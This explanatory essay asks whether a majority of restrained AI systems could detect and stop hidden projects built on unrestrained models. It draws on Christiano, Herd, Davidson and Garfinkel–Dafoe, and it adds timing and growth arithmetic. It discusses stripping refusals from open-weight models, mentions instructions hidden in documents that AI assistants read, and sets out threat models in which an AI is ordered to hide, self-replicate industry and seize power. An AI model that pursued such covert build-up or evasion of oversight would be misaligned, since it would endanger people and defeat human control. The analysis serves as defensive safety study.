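# Can a restrained majority of AI systems detect and counter projects run on unrestrained models?

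## What would restrained AI systems have to do to stop a hidden project?

Companies that build AI models usually train them to refuse some requests, so a model may help a student with a chemistry essay but refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent. A restrained model is an AI system that its developer built and deployed to refuse help with a defined class of projects. An unrestrained model was never given such refusals, or someone removed them, and it runs on machines where no provider can monitor or withdraw it. Suppose most of the world's AI systems are restrained and work for states, companies and other institutions, while a few actors run unrestrained ones. Could the restrained systems and the people they work for detect a forbidden project and stop it in time?

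Unrestrained models are hard to rule out because some developers publish open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines these as models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and train further. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.) Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and a user can remove the refusals with some inexpensive further training. Licences do not solve this problem. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway. Well-meaning users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it to a harmless task (Özcan et al., 2025), and standard tests often miss the change.

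A minority actor is a person, group, company or state that holds a small share of the world's AI and resources and uses an unrestrained model. A project is a sustained effort towards something the restraint forbids. It takes weeks, months or years, so a defender has time to interrupt it. Sending one fraudulent email is misuse but not a project, because it is over in a minute and leaves no time to intervene.

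### The long reflection, and why one success can end it

The strictest standard for such a restraint comes from moral philosophy. Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe, takes no irreversible steps and works out what it values. In Ord's plan, which the forum post *What is existential security?* reproduces at length, humanity first lowers the risk of permanent catastrophe and keeps it low. It then reflects, and starts to pursue its potential only after that.

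The case for waiting is that a civilisation that spread to the stars too early could take its moral errors along. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), a collection of early statements of the idea, includes an interview in which MacAskill observed that Aristotle, though clever and morally serious, defended slavery. People alive now probably hold some views that are as badly wrong. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed waiting times from centuries to perhaps a million years.

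Over such a span, a ban on irreversible steps lasts only if every attempt to break it is stopped, because a single success ends it for everybody. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the ban has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred. For the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, its yearly risk of failure could be no more than about one in 95,000.

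Ord's example is about catastrophes, but the same arithmetic applies to hidden projects. If the risk of a catastrophe stays at 1% per century, humanity has another hundred centuries on average, but if it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every century, there is a better than 90% chance that the catastrophe never happens. A defence that never improves will therefore eventually fail. It has to improve fast enough to outpace any growth in the number of people able to attempt such projects.

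MacAskill's more recent essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, a society on track for a very good future, whatever that future turns out to be. Its provisional list of what such a society needs includes enough stability that no one can easily overturn the society's arrangements. The essay leaves open how to achieve that stability.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) object to the ban in *Liberalism Forever*. They note that growth of 3% a year would make the economy roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. Growth on that scale brings radical change, so a 200-year reflection meant to prepare for such change would first have to block even modest growth. They wonder whether it would also need bans on AI development and space settlement. Their objection also matters for enforcement, because a restrained majority can only hope to enforce a short list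 of prohibitions. A ban on launching one type of spacecraft would affect very few workshops, while a ban on every change that would be too hard to reverse would reach into most of the economy and take something close to a world government to police.

### Three kinds of project

Restraints much milder than the long reflection raise the same enforcement problem, though how serious a single failure would be depends on what the minority actor is trying to do.

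An attack aims to do damage, for example by shutting down a power grid or releasing a pathogen. Its preparation may be secret, but the damage is usually visible, and most victims survive and can repair the damage and respond. One successful attack can be terrible without ending the restraint. Defenders also have some chances to counter an attack after it starts, because a pathogen takes time to spread and an intruder takes time to move through a network.

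A secret build-up of computing power, factories, weapons, money or influence becomes dangerous when nobody is strong enough to reverse it. People disagree about how much power that takes. Goldstein and Salib observe that one account of how a set of values could become permanent, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic dominance. No entity in history has met that description. This is a good reason to doubt that a small group could quietly take over the world. It is less reassuring about enforcement, because an actor needs far less than world dominance to make a raid on its facilities too dangerous to attempt.

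An irreversible step may harm nobody at the time. The standard example is a self-copying space probe, which would fly to another star system and build more probes from the material there. If it leaves fast enough, nothing launched later will catch it. MacAskill has warned that space resources may go by "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs them first keeps them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners seldom stay on top, citing Standard Oil and U.S. Steel, which started with enormous advantages but don't dominate their markets today. That is a fair point about firms that trade with their neighbours and that a court can break up, but it is less convincing for an owner whose property is many light years from the nearest court. Even if trade later redistributed the holdings, the launch would already have settled the decision that the long reflection was supposed to keep open.

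One project can combine all of these. A group that wants to launch probes needs an industrial base first, and it might attack a tracking network to hide the launch. The defender's best chance to stop it is then during the industrial build-up, because that stage takes longest and involves the most people and material.

### Stopping the actor, or hardening the world

To counter a project, a defender can stop the actor by making arrests, seizing hardware, cutting off power, sabotaging the project, or striking a bargain that persuades the actor to give up. The defender can instead prepare the world to withstand an attack, by fixing the software flaw it would exploit, stockpiling vaccines, or keeping spare transformers for the grid.

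Hardening does not require anyone to find the project, which is a large advantage. A repaired flaw is closed to every attacker, including unknown ones. If a defender gets a new ability before the minority actor does, it can use the interval to find and fix the weaknesses that ability would expose. The drawback is that the defender has to deal with every route an attacker might take, because one open route is enough for an attack.

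Hardening can help a great deal against attacks. Against a secret build-up, it means keeping enough strength elsewhere that the newcomer never becomes too powerful to stop, which takes a lot of resources and may look to outsiders like the start of an arms race. Hardening does almost nothing against an irreversible step such as launching a space probe. The launch damages nothing on Earth that anyone could reinforce, and the obvious way to deny the probe a destination, getting there first, would itself violate the ban. The defender has to stop the actor before the launch.

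### The timing condition

Stopping an actor is a race against the project's completion. Let *L* be the detection lag, the time between the project's start and the moment a defender able to act knows of it. Let *D* be the time the defender takes to decide, *A* the time the action takes to work, and *T* the time the project needs from start to finish. The defence wins only if

*L* + *D* + *A* < *T*

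Physical security has long used this inequality. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design* from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called it the principle of timely detection, under which guards must respond in less time than the intruder still needs when the first alarm goes off. Winn Schwartau, who brought the idea to computer security, gives the example of a jewel robbery. If the alarm and the police together take 121 seconds to get someone to the jeweller's shop, the window must hold for longer than that to protect the jewels.

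Suppose a project needs 24 months. The defender learns of it after 15 months, spends 3 months deciding and needs 4 months to act. The response is complete at month 22, 2 months before the project would finish. Aragon uses the term "critical detection point" for the last point at which detection still leaves enough time to respond. In this example, it falls just before month 17.

If AI shortens the project to 12 months and nothing else changes, the actor finishes 3 months before the defender learns of it, so deciding or acting faster would not help. The critical detection point moves to month 5. The table shows this case and two others, with all figures in months.

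| What AI speeds up | *T* | *L* | *D* | *A* | Defender's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 15 | 3 | 4 | +2 |
| The project only | 12 | 15 | 3 | 4 | −10 |
| The project and detection | 12 | 7.5 | 3 | 4 | −2.5 |
| Everything equally | 12 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2 | +1 |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the defence stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. The third case seems more likely. Software can search records and satellite images faster, but a cabinet, court or alliance may still need three months to agree on a raid, whatever tools it has. If those two terms still total seven months, the defender in this example has to find a 12-month project within its first five months.

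The example also treats each term as a fixed number, but in practice the terms would vary from case to case. If the defender finds nine projects in ten by month 15 and the tenth at month 20, the average detection time looks early enough, but the tenth project still succeeds. If ten independent attempts at an irreversible step each have that one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. The outcome therefore depends on the slowest detections, and a minority actor will work hard to delay its own.

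In Aragon's scheme, a suspicious signal counts as a detection only once someone has assessed it, and the rate of nuisance alarms is one measure of a system's performance. An AI system that flags a thousand suspicious warehouses has therefore not yet shortened the delay in detecting the one that holds the project. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, sets a maximum delay in advance. Its "detection time" is the longest that may elapse between the diversion of a given amount of nuclear material and its discovery. Inspectors can plan around this limit because they know which material they are counting, but a defender looking for an unknown project on an unrestrained model has no such inventory.

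Restrained systems would also have to respond in time once they had detected a hidden project. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked the aircraft and told ground control he had done so. Despite this warning, the aircraft landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not operate before 8 on weekdays (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017, *When to Invest in Security?*).

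Arms control has met the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts) returns to Iklé's complaint that the debate of the time focused on detecting violations and neglected how to respond to them. A year before his 1961 article, Iklé (1960) had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. Those consequences might be bad publicity, political retaliation, or military measures that restore the earlier balance or go beyond it. A credible threat of such consequences can prevent a project from starting, which is better than winning the race. The threat works least well against someone who wants to take an irreversible step badly enough to accept the punishment, because punishment does not bring the probe back.

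Each term of the condition depends on different facts. The detection lag depends on what traces a hidden project leaves and how much surveillance it would take to pick them up reliably. Past weapons programmes give some idea of how long concealment can last. The times to decide and to act depend on what a defender can do about a project once it has found one, and on whether restraint makes defenders slower or weaker. The length of the project depends on how good the unrestrained model is, and therefore on the capability lead, which is how many months earlier the restrained side has a given ability. Hardening depends on the same lead and on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent by an attacker. The cyber events of 2026 offer a test of both on real networks. Being in the majority could help with every term at once, if greater numbers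 lead to earlier detection and faster action.

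## Does being the majority give restrained AI the advantage?

The best-known argument that a majority is enough comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he imagined a world in which AI systems with their own goals control 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. He argued that people could then expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The argument also applies to a minority actor with an unrestrained model, because it depends only on how many resources each side has and what each side can do with them.

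If the majority is divided into 99 coalitions, each as large as the minority, the world has 100 players of equal size. If a coalition can also do something equivalent to anything the minority can do to gain influence, such as investing in chip factories or hiring the best engineers, then no player has an advantage over any other. Each can expect 1% of whatever there is to win, and the 99 coalitions together can expect 99%. Christiano took this symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who had worked it out for games in which the players divide a fixed total.

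Christiano calls the assumption that both sides have equivalent moves the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory, but neither side has to observe the other's strategy, as long as the same move is open to both. The coalitions gain "flexible influence", such as money or computing power, which they can use once they have decided what they want, so it suits a majority in the middle of a long reflection. An AI working for people can run the same business as its rival and earn the profits for them instead. However, only the majority can copy the other side's strategies. Dealing mainly with people who share your values works better the more of them there are, so a minority can't get the same benefit from it as a majority.

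Even if all of this holds, it protects the majority's share but does not enforce a ban. The majority keeps 99% only on average. In a winner-takes-all contest among 100 equal players, the minority has a 1% chance of taking everything, and that risk builds up with every further contest. The majority could also keep 99% of the world's industry and still fail to stop a self-copying probe from leaving the solar system. Christiano's closing remark is more relevant to enforcement. He points out that a large coalition does not have to match what a minority does, because it can simply stop the minority from doing it. To do that, the 99 coalitions have to know about the project and act together.

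### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano thought the assumption was not strictly true but close enough to plan around, and he listed eleven ways it could fail.

| What breaks the symmetry | How | How much it worried Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build capable AI, but not AI that works for them | Most of all |
| Value drift | Later generations want different things from earlier ones | About a tenth as much as other kinds of drift |
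| Institutions | Organisations that chase easily measured targets outcompete others | Less than AI alignment, but a real problem |
| Human fragility | A rival that needs no living people can threaten a plague | Extreme defences would work, but people would hate them |
| Manipulation | Someone changes what a person wants, and so what that person's AI does | Isolation would help, at a high social cost |
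| Uneven persuasion | Simple ideologies spread more easily than subtle values | More than fragility |
| Bargaining | The 1% threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Unsure, possibly a big deal |
| Recklessness | An actor indifferent to disaster uses productive but risky technology | Little |
| Unity | Actors with simple, explicit goals form more efficient coalitions | Little |
| Simulations | Influence over simulated civilisations might change the best strategy | Little |
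| Other preferences | People spend on other things and have scruples about how they gain resources | Little, but without much confidence |

Readers of Christiano's essay were more doubtful. On the forum that published it, 23 of them estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on. The median estimate was 28%, and only four were above 50%.

AI alignment, Christiano's biggest worry, is less of a problem for the majority in this scenario because its AI already refuses forbidden projects and otherwise follows instructions. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that people who held 99% of resources, had solved alignment and weren't fighting each other would probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how the world would reach that position, but suggested that malicious actors might build dangerous AI deliberately.

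The minority's advantage in bargaining is harder to dismiss. A majority cannot answer a threat to destroy the world with the same threat, because it would be threatening its own property and people. A minority actor that cares little about either can use the threat to demand far more than its share, and this may work even if the actor never carries out the threat.

Scruples also matter more than their place in the table suggests. Christiano accepted that if people feel strongly enough about how they gain resources, an actor without such feelings could pull ahead. He wrote that this would probably break the assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". When restrained models refuse a strategy that is a good way to gain power, the majority won't copy it and has to rely on stopping whoever uses it.

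A bargain won't always help either. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguished between contests that everyone would like to escape and contests that one side enjoys. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend less on weapons, so they have something to agree on. Carlsmith's example of a side that enjoys the contest is a "locust", an imagined actor that only wants to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody can offer it a deal it would prefer. The others would have to prevent such an actor from arising or growing, and Carlsmith finds the control this would take frightening in itself.

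A commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that a race to launch space probes could likewise favour whoever reflects least. The same commenter thought it about 80% likely that conflict in space favours the defender, in which case locusts could not simply overrun everyone else. Strong defences would help protect a majority trying to enforce a ban on launches, but they would also protect whatever the first launcher had settled.

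### Can an AI that defers to people plan as well?

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, raised another objection in the comments. An AI that defers to its users respects their short-term wishes, even mistaken ones, while an unrestrained AI can plan for the long term with superhuman skill. If restrained systems can only carry out plans that people understand and approve of, they may be unable to match an unrestrained system's best plans.

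Christiano replied that by short-term wishes he meant something like an instruction to acquire flexible influence and leave the user in control of it, not an instruction to start a car company because car companies are supposed to be profitable. An AI told to acquire flexible influence can search for strategies as thoroughly as its rival. If the rival's resources look more useful than its own, the user would want it to gather those instead.

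Dai was not satisfied, and compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may see that the program is taking better positions, but your only recourse is to hand every decision to a program of your own that plays to win. Similarly, a restrained majority could keep up only by giving away the control that restraint was supposed to preserve.

The objection is strongest for an open-ended contest over the long-run future, where nobody knows in advance which resources will matter. Stopping a project is a narrower job. A government can tell its AI systems to look for undeclared computing clusters, and can check what they find, without handing over its whole strategy. But each check adds to the decision time *D*.

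### An opponent nobody knows about

Dai also suggested that a rival might follow a long-term strategy that the other side could not observe or understand. Christiano answered that the majority could copy the strategy without observing it, because its AI can use whatever procedure the rival used to find it. This is a good answer while both sides are only accumulating resources. Ninety-nine coalitions can build factories at full speed without knowing that a hundredth is secretly building them too.

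The answer fails once the hidden minority attacks. Suppose the minority's best plan is to grow quietly and then disable everyone else in one blow. The majority could likewise use overwhelming force to disable the minority, and with 99 times the resources it would probably succeed. But until the majority finds its target, only the minority can use this strategy, however large the majority is. Striking at everyone who might be hiding something would mostly hit the majority's own members.

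In the timing condition, superior strength mainly shortens the action time *A*. It helps little until the detection lag *L* is over.

### The case for the first mover

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) used this asymmetry to argue for nearly the opposite of Christiano's conclusion. He assumed that developers build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and that it follows its owner's orders. He also assumed that it spreads unchecked until many groups have systems that can improve themselves without human help.

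Eventually, someone orders such a system to hide. It builds factories that build more factories, uses their output to make itself more intelligent, and develops new weapons until it has one that will succeed. If ordinary factories are too easy to find, it can build underground or far from Earth. Herd thinks whoever does this first probably wins. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. All the players would be safer if they held back, but anyone who holds back while another attacks may lose everything.

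The least scrupulous owner is likely to move first, because a decent person wouldn't start by asking an AI to hide and build a robot army. The risk therefore grows with the number of owners. Herd observes that the world has so far survived a nuclear standoff, but with only nine participants. If each owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving such an order, the chance that at least one does is about 0.9% a year with nine owners and 63% with a thousand.

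One commenter saw a contradiction in this. Herd had also argued that the first group to build AGI would probably not attempt a "pivotal act", a step that prevents anyone else from building a rival, because it would be too risky or too bloody. But if the first attack wins, it is a pivotal act, and a better-intentioned group could have carried one out earlier. If such an act is too hard, the attacker can't stop new rivals from appearing either, and hasn't really won.

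Herd agreed that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but answered that some people are more willing to use them than others. He argued that responsible people will put off an act that would succeed but be difficult and bloody, perhaps until it has become bloodier, and the worst actor may act first. The discussion did change his forecast. Two days after posting, he added that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt prevention before the technology spread, even at considerable risk. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the people in a majority would use force against a project that had not yet harmed anyone.

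Another commenter objected that defenders could grow exponentially too, so everything could change quickly while the two sides' relative strength stayed the same. Herd found this clarification helpful and restated his concern. He thought the worst actor would be the first to grow at full speed, because others would be reluctant to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, over to military industry.

A third reply was that having more players also creates a larger natural alliance against any aggressor, much as the people who inspect open-source software outnumber those who try to slip malicious code into it. Herd doubted that the alliance would matter as much as it has in the past. A state that starts a nuclear war expects to suffer terribly, but an actor with self-sufficient factories and a very capable AI might expect to survive and might not need allies. He accepted that the question was whether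 anyone could conceal such rapid growth, and he feared that preventing it would require surveillance everywhere.

One reader of Herd's post noted that early self-improving AI would also be hard to build in secret, because it would still need either a large cluster of commercial chips or extremely precise manufacturing. Herd agreed that this delayed the danger, at least until robots with roughly human skill were on sale, which he expected within ten years.

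Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, argued that a pre-emptive act is necessary only if some form of conflict favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone can prepare for it with few resources or without being noticed. Tyre thought these conditions would probably hold, because an attacker can choose the kind of conflict that suits it. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, likewise warn that victory in a single domain could be enough to break an entire defence, though they consider the overall balance uncertain. Being the majority helps most when a weapon takes a lot of material to build, because the majority has more of it and large amounts are harder for the minority to hide.

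### How long would 1% take to catch up?

If both sides grow exponentially at the same rate, the minority stays at 1% forever. To catch up, it has to grow faster. Let *s* be its starting share, *g* its growth rate and *G* the majority's growth rate. The two sides are equal after a time

*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / (*g* − *G*)

Suppose the minority doubles every year and the majority every two years. Then *g* is ln 2, or 0.693, and *G* is half that, so the difference is 0.347. The majority starts 99 times larger, and ln 99 is 4.595. The minority therefore catches up after 4.595 / 0.347, or about 13, years.

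The next table gives the time to parity for other cases. The majority doubles every two years throughout.

| Minority's starting share | Minority doubles every 18 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 years | 6.3 years | 2.1 years | 3.3 months |
| 1% | 40 years | 13.3 years | 4.4 years | 6.9 months |
| 0.1% | 60 years | 19.9 years | 6.6 years | 10.4 months |
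| 0.01% | 80 years | 26.6 years | 8.9 years | 13.9 months |

The difference in growth rates matters more than the starting share. If the minority's resources double every year and the majority's every 24 months, starting with a tenth of the resources adds only about 6.6 years to the time the minority needs to catch up. The majority can gain the same amount of time by doubling every 18 months instead.

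A raid may also become too dangerous long before the minority reaches parity. In the 13-year example, the minority reaches a tenth of the world's resources in just under seven years. But it has to grow about 120-fold to get that far and about 9,800-fold to reach parity, and staying hidden through that much growth is much harder than hiding at the start.

Even 1% is a large starting share. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so 1% of it is $4 trillion. A group with $4 million has a hundred-millionth of the total. If its capital doubled every year while the majority's doubled every two years, it would need 53 years to catch up. If its capital doubled every month, it would need a little over two years.

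Davidson worked through a similar case for an AI company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital. If this doubled every month for nine months, the company would have $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion the rest of the world owned at the start. He doubted that growth would be this fast immediately after AGI and estimated a doubling time of about one year. At that rate, the company would need 8.6 years to catch up if everyone else's capital stayed constant, and about 17 years if it doubled every two years. He later found faster doubling more plausible for the period after AI systems have rapidly improved their own software.

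### What could open a growth gap?

A minority could reinvest more of its resources than the majority does. Christiano considered an AI that holds 1% of resources and devotes all of them to future influence, while people devote a tenth of their 99%. The AI's 1 then competes against 9.9 instead of 99, so it can expect about 9% of the influence. He called this a one-time advantage, which the majority could take back by taxing savers.

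The majority's loss happens only once if it sets aside a fund and reinvests everything the fund earns, because the fund then grows as fast as the minority. If the majority consumes part of its income every year, the loss compounds. In the simplest growth models, the growth rate is proportional to the share of income reinvested. An actor that reinvests all its income would then grow twice as fast as a majority that reinvests half, which is the gap in the 13-year example.

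The majority could grow faster because it is larger. Davidson expects AGI to make growth accelerate, because an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. He illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. Larger economies grow faster under this equation. By the time the majority had grown tenfold, an isolated minority that started at 1% would have grown by less than 1%, and its share would have fallen to about 0.1%.

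Trade would change this result, since countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A hidden actor can't trade openly, so it would benefit much less from trade. It would also struggle without outside suppliers, any of which could report it. Davidson points out that even the leading AI developer would probably want help from firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, and that those firms could demand a large part of the profits.

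Davidson doubts that one country could outgrow the world, mainly because technology spreads. Copying a discovery is easier than making it, and those who are behind can catch up by studying what the leaders publish and sell. A hidden actor can do this without revealing any of its own work. But copying only brings it up to the majority's level of technology, and to keep growing faster than the majority after that, it needs something the majority doesn't have.

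A technical head start might let a small group overtake a much larger one. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a forecaster who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued that even a small country could outgrow everyone else. It would need a lead of years, or perhaps only months, and the others would have to not attack or blockade it. If the leader advances at 100 times the normal pace, rivals who need months to take apart and copy a new product will find it already obsolete.

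Davidson objected that very capable AI should speed up copying as much as invention. The forecaster largely agreed that this holds if both sides have such AI, but had been imagining a leader whose rivals did not. Davidson accepted that the leader could win if it owned more than half of the world's useful physical capital before the others caught up. This is fairly reassuring if the majority's restrained models are as good as the minority's, because the majority can then copy at the same speed. It is much less reassuring if the minority gets several months ahead.

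The majority's largest disadvantage could come from its own restraint, if it bans expansion into space and someone else breaks the ban. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. An actor that captured a millionth of the sun's output would therefore have more than a thousand times as much energy as reaches the whole planet, and the majority could match it only by breaking the ban too.

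## When does attack beat defence, and does more AI on both sides change that?

Even if a majority owns most of the world's factories and computers, how much protection it can get from them depends on the offence-defence balance. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the majority can protect itself cheaply. But if stopping a $1 million attack takes $1 billion of defence, even a majority with 99 times the attacker's resources can't afford it.

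Political scientists developed the idea of an offence-defence balance to explain wars over territory. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics who said the theory had no accepted definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Scholars have also argued for decades about the balance in computer networks, and lean towards the view that attackers have the edge, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects AI to affect the balance more directly there than in other domains, because AI is a digital technology.

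The balance between attack and defence varies by domain because the two sides have different tasks in each. Soldiers advancing across open ground are easier to hit than soldiers behind cover, and by an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of assault. An intruder in a computer network faces little physical risk and can try thousands of routes, only one of which has to work. But a software company can fix a flaw on a billion machines with a single update, faster than any army can fortify a border.

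### Spending more on both sides

Even within one domain, the balance can change with the amount both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) starts with the example of a wall. A wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. With twice the resources on both sides, the defence might well have done better.

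Their model of an invasion illustrates the effect. A front has ten points, and at most one unit of troops can fight effectively at each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops and loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. If each side has an army of one unit, 0.8 units get through. If each has two, the defender has 0.2 units at each point, and the attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 through in total. If each has five, the defender has half a unit at each point and nothing gets through.

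So growth on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less spending, some gaps remain that an attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at one point or more, and fails if it fails at all of them.

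Missile defence probably breaks the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, two missiles out of ten get through. With a hundred of each, twenty get through, and the ship is no harder to sink than before. To avoid this, the defender would need a solid wall of interceptors, which would start to get in one another's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might form such a wall, though Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

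In these models, better AI works much like extra spending, because it lets each side do more of what it was already doing. More AI on both sides can therefore favour either one, depending on how much they already invest and whether the defender can ever cover everything.

### A hundred software flaws

Software is the case where that question has the most practical weight. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that would let an intruder in, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability *p*, independently of each other. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it, which has probability *p*, and the defender misses it, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

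100*p*(1 − *p*)

The attacker has 9 such flaws at *p* = 0.1, 25 at *p* = 0.5 and 1 at *p* = 0.99. Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

This is a version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model, and it assumes that every fix reaches every machine. If users instead install only 80% of the fixes, the defender closes a flaw with probability 0.8*p*, and the attacker has 100*p*(1 − 0.8*p*) usable flaws on a typical machine.

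| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if users install every fix | 95% of fixes | 80% of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 26 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 13 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 6 | 21 |

Slow installation of fixes hardly matters while both sides are bad at finding flaws, because there are few fixes to install, but it becomes almost the only thing that matters once both are very good at it. If 80% of fixes are installed, a defender that finds all 100 flaws in a system still leaves 20 open, so a better flaw-finding AI would help it little further. The defender needs hospitals, utilities and households to install the fixes that already exist.

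The table leaves out another harm of late installation. An attacker can study a published fix to learn about a flaw it had missed, then exploit that flaw on machines that don't have the fix yet. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap. If the attacker learns the flaw behind every published fix, it has 35 usable flaws at *p* = 0.5 instead of 30.

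Finding a flaw is also easier than repairing it. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An attacker with an equally good but independent search would find about 30 unpatched flaws for every hundred planted, compared with 18 if the defender had patched everything it found. AI tools have improved a lot since that contest, but the gap between finding and patching matters more here than either rate, because the attacker never has to write a patch that keeps the program working.

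Assuming independence may make the defender's position look worse than it is. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender will already have repaired many of those the attacker finds. At *p* = 0.5, complete overlap would reduce the attacker's 25 flaws to none. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the best data from before AI tools suggested that people seldom find flaws others have already found, but they thought automated tools might overlap more. A minority actor running a popular open-weight model would search with a tool the defenders also have, though it could still direct the model to obscure programs that nobody else checks.

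### New code, new flaws

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out how much depends on this. They were studying attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, but their mathematics applies to any list of weaknesses. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, each round of testing finds any open one with a probability of at least *ε*, and every repair works and lasts. The chance that any attack is still open after *t* rounds is then at most

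*N*(1 − *ε*)*ᵗ*

If each round has a 5% chance of finding any given attack, 185 rounds are enough to close all of 100 attacks with 99% confidence, and 277 rounds are enough for 10,000. A hundred times as many attacks require only about 50% more rounds, which greatly helps a defender whose system does not change.

For most defenders, the list of flaws to fix keeps growing, because new features add flaws and later changes to a system can undo repairs. The defender will eventually close each attack, but another may be open at every moment. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defence to win decisively in the long run if defenders came to find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Defenders have one natural advantage in that race, because a developer can search new code for flaws before anyone outside has seen it.

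Direct contests between AI agents provide evidence against an automatic advantage for attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) examined competitions in which each side attacks the other's servers while defending its own. When a defence counted only if the service also stayed online, the agents' success at defending did not differ significantly from their success at breaking in. This result doesn't prove that attack and defence were equally successful, and the contests leave out real-world delays, such as a hospital taking months to install an update.

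A majority can also benefit from its numbers if its members warn one another. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who can choose between many entry points. Extra entry points no longer help the attacker if a warning from one fully informs detection at all the others. Left to themselves, organisations would spend too much on private defences, which mainly send the attacker to a neighbour, and too little on shared warnings, which protect everyone. Ninety-nine coalitions that keep their intrusion records secret are therefore much weaker than one would expect from their combined budget.

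### Does a defender need the attacker's skills?

In the flaw model, *p* is the same for both sides, but restrained AI might know less about attacks than its opponent. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* holds that this would be a serious weakness, because defensive AI needs at least all the capabilities that an attacking AI would need to cause a catastrophe. Both have to understand the same systems and search them for weaknesses. Criminal hackers who change sides make good security staff, and the reverse would also be true. The defender often needs extra skills too, such as tracking suspects.

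*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that software defenders should use AI agents to break into their own systems and learn how an attack would go. Developers who focus on safe AI mostly avoid teaching it to attack. If the paper is right, removing all knowledge of hacking from a model would also make it much less useful for defence.

One counterargument to the symmetry thesis is that an attacker has to find at least one weakness, while a defender has to make sure there are none. The defender can sometimes do this without looking for individual weaknesses. Formal verification, for example, uses mathematical proof to rule out a whole class of flaws in a program, and someone who can write such proofs may be a poor hacker. Similarly, good air filtration makes a hospital safer from many airborne diseases, even if its engineers know no virology.

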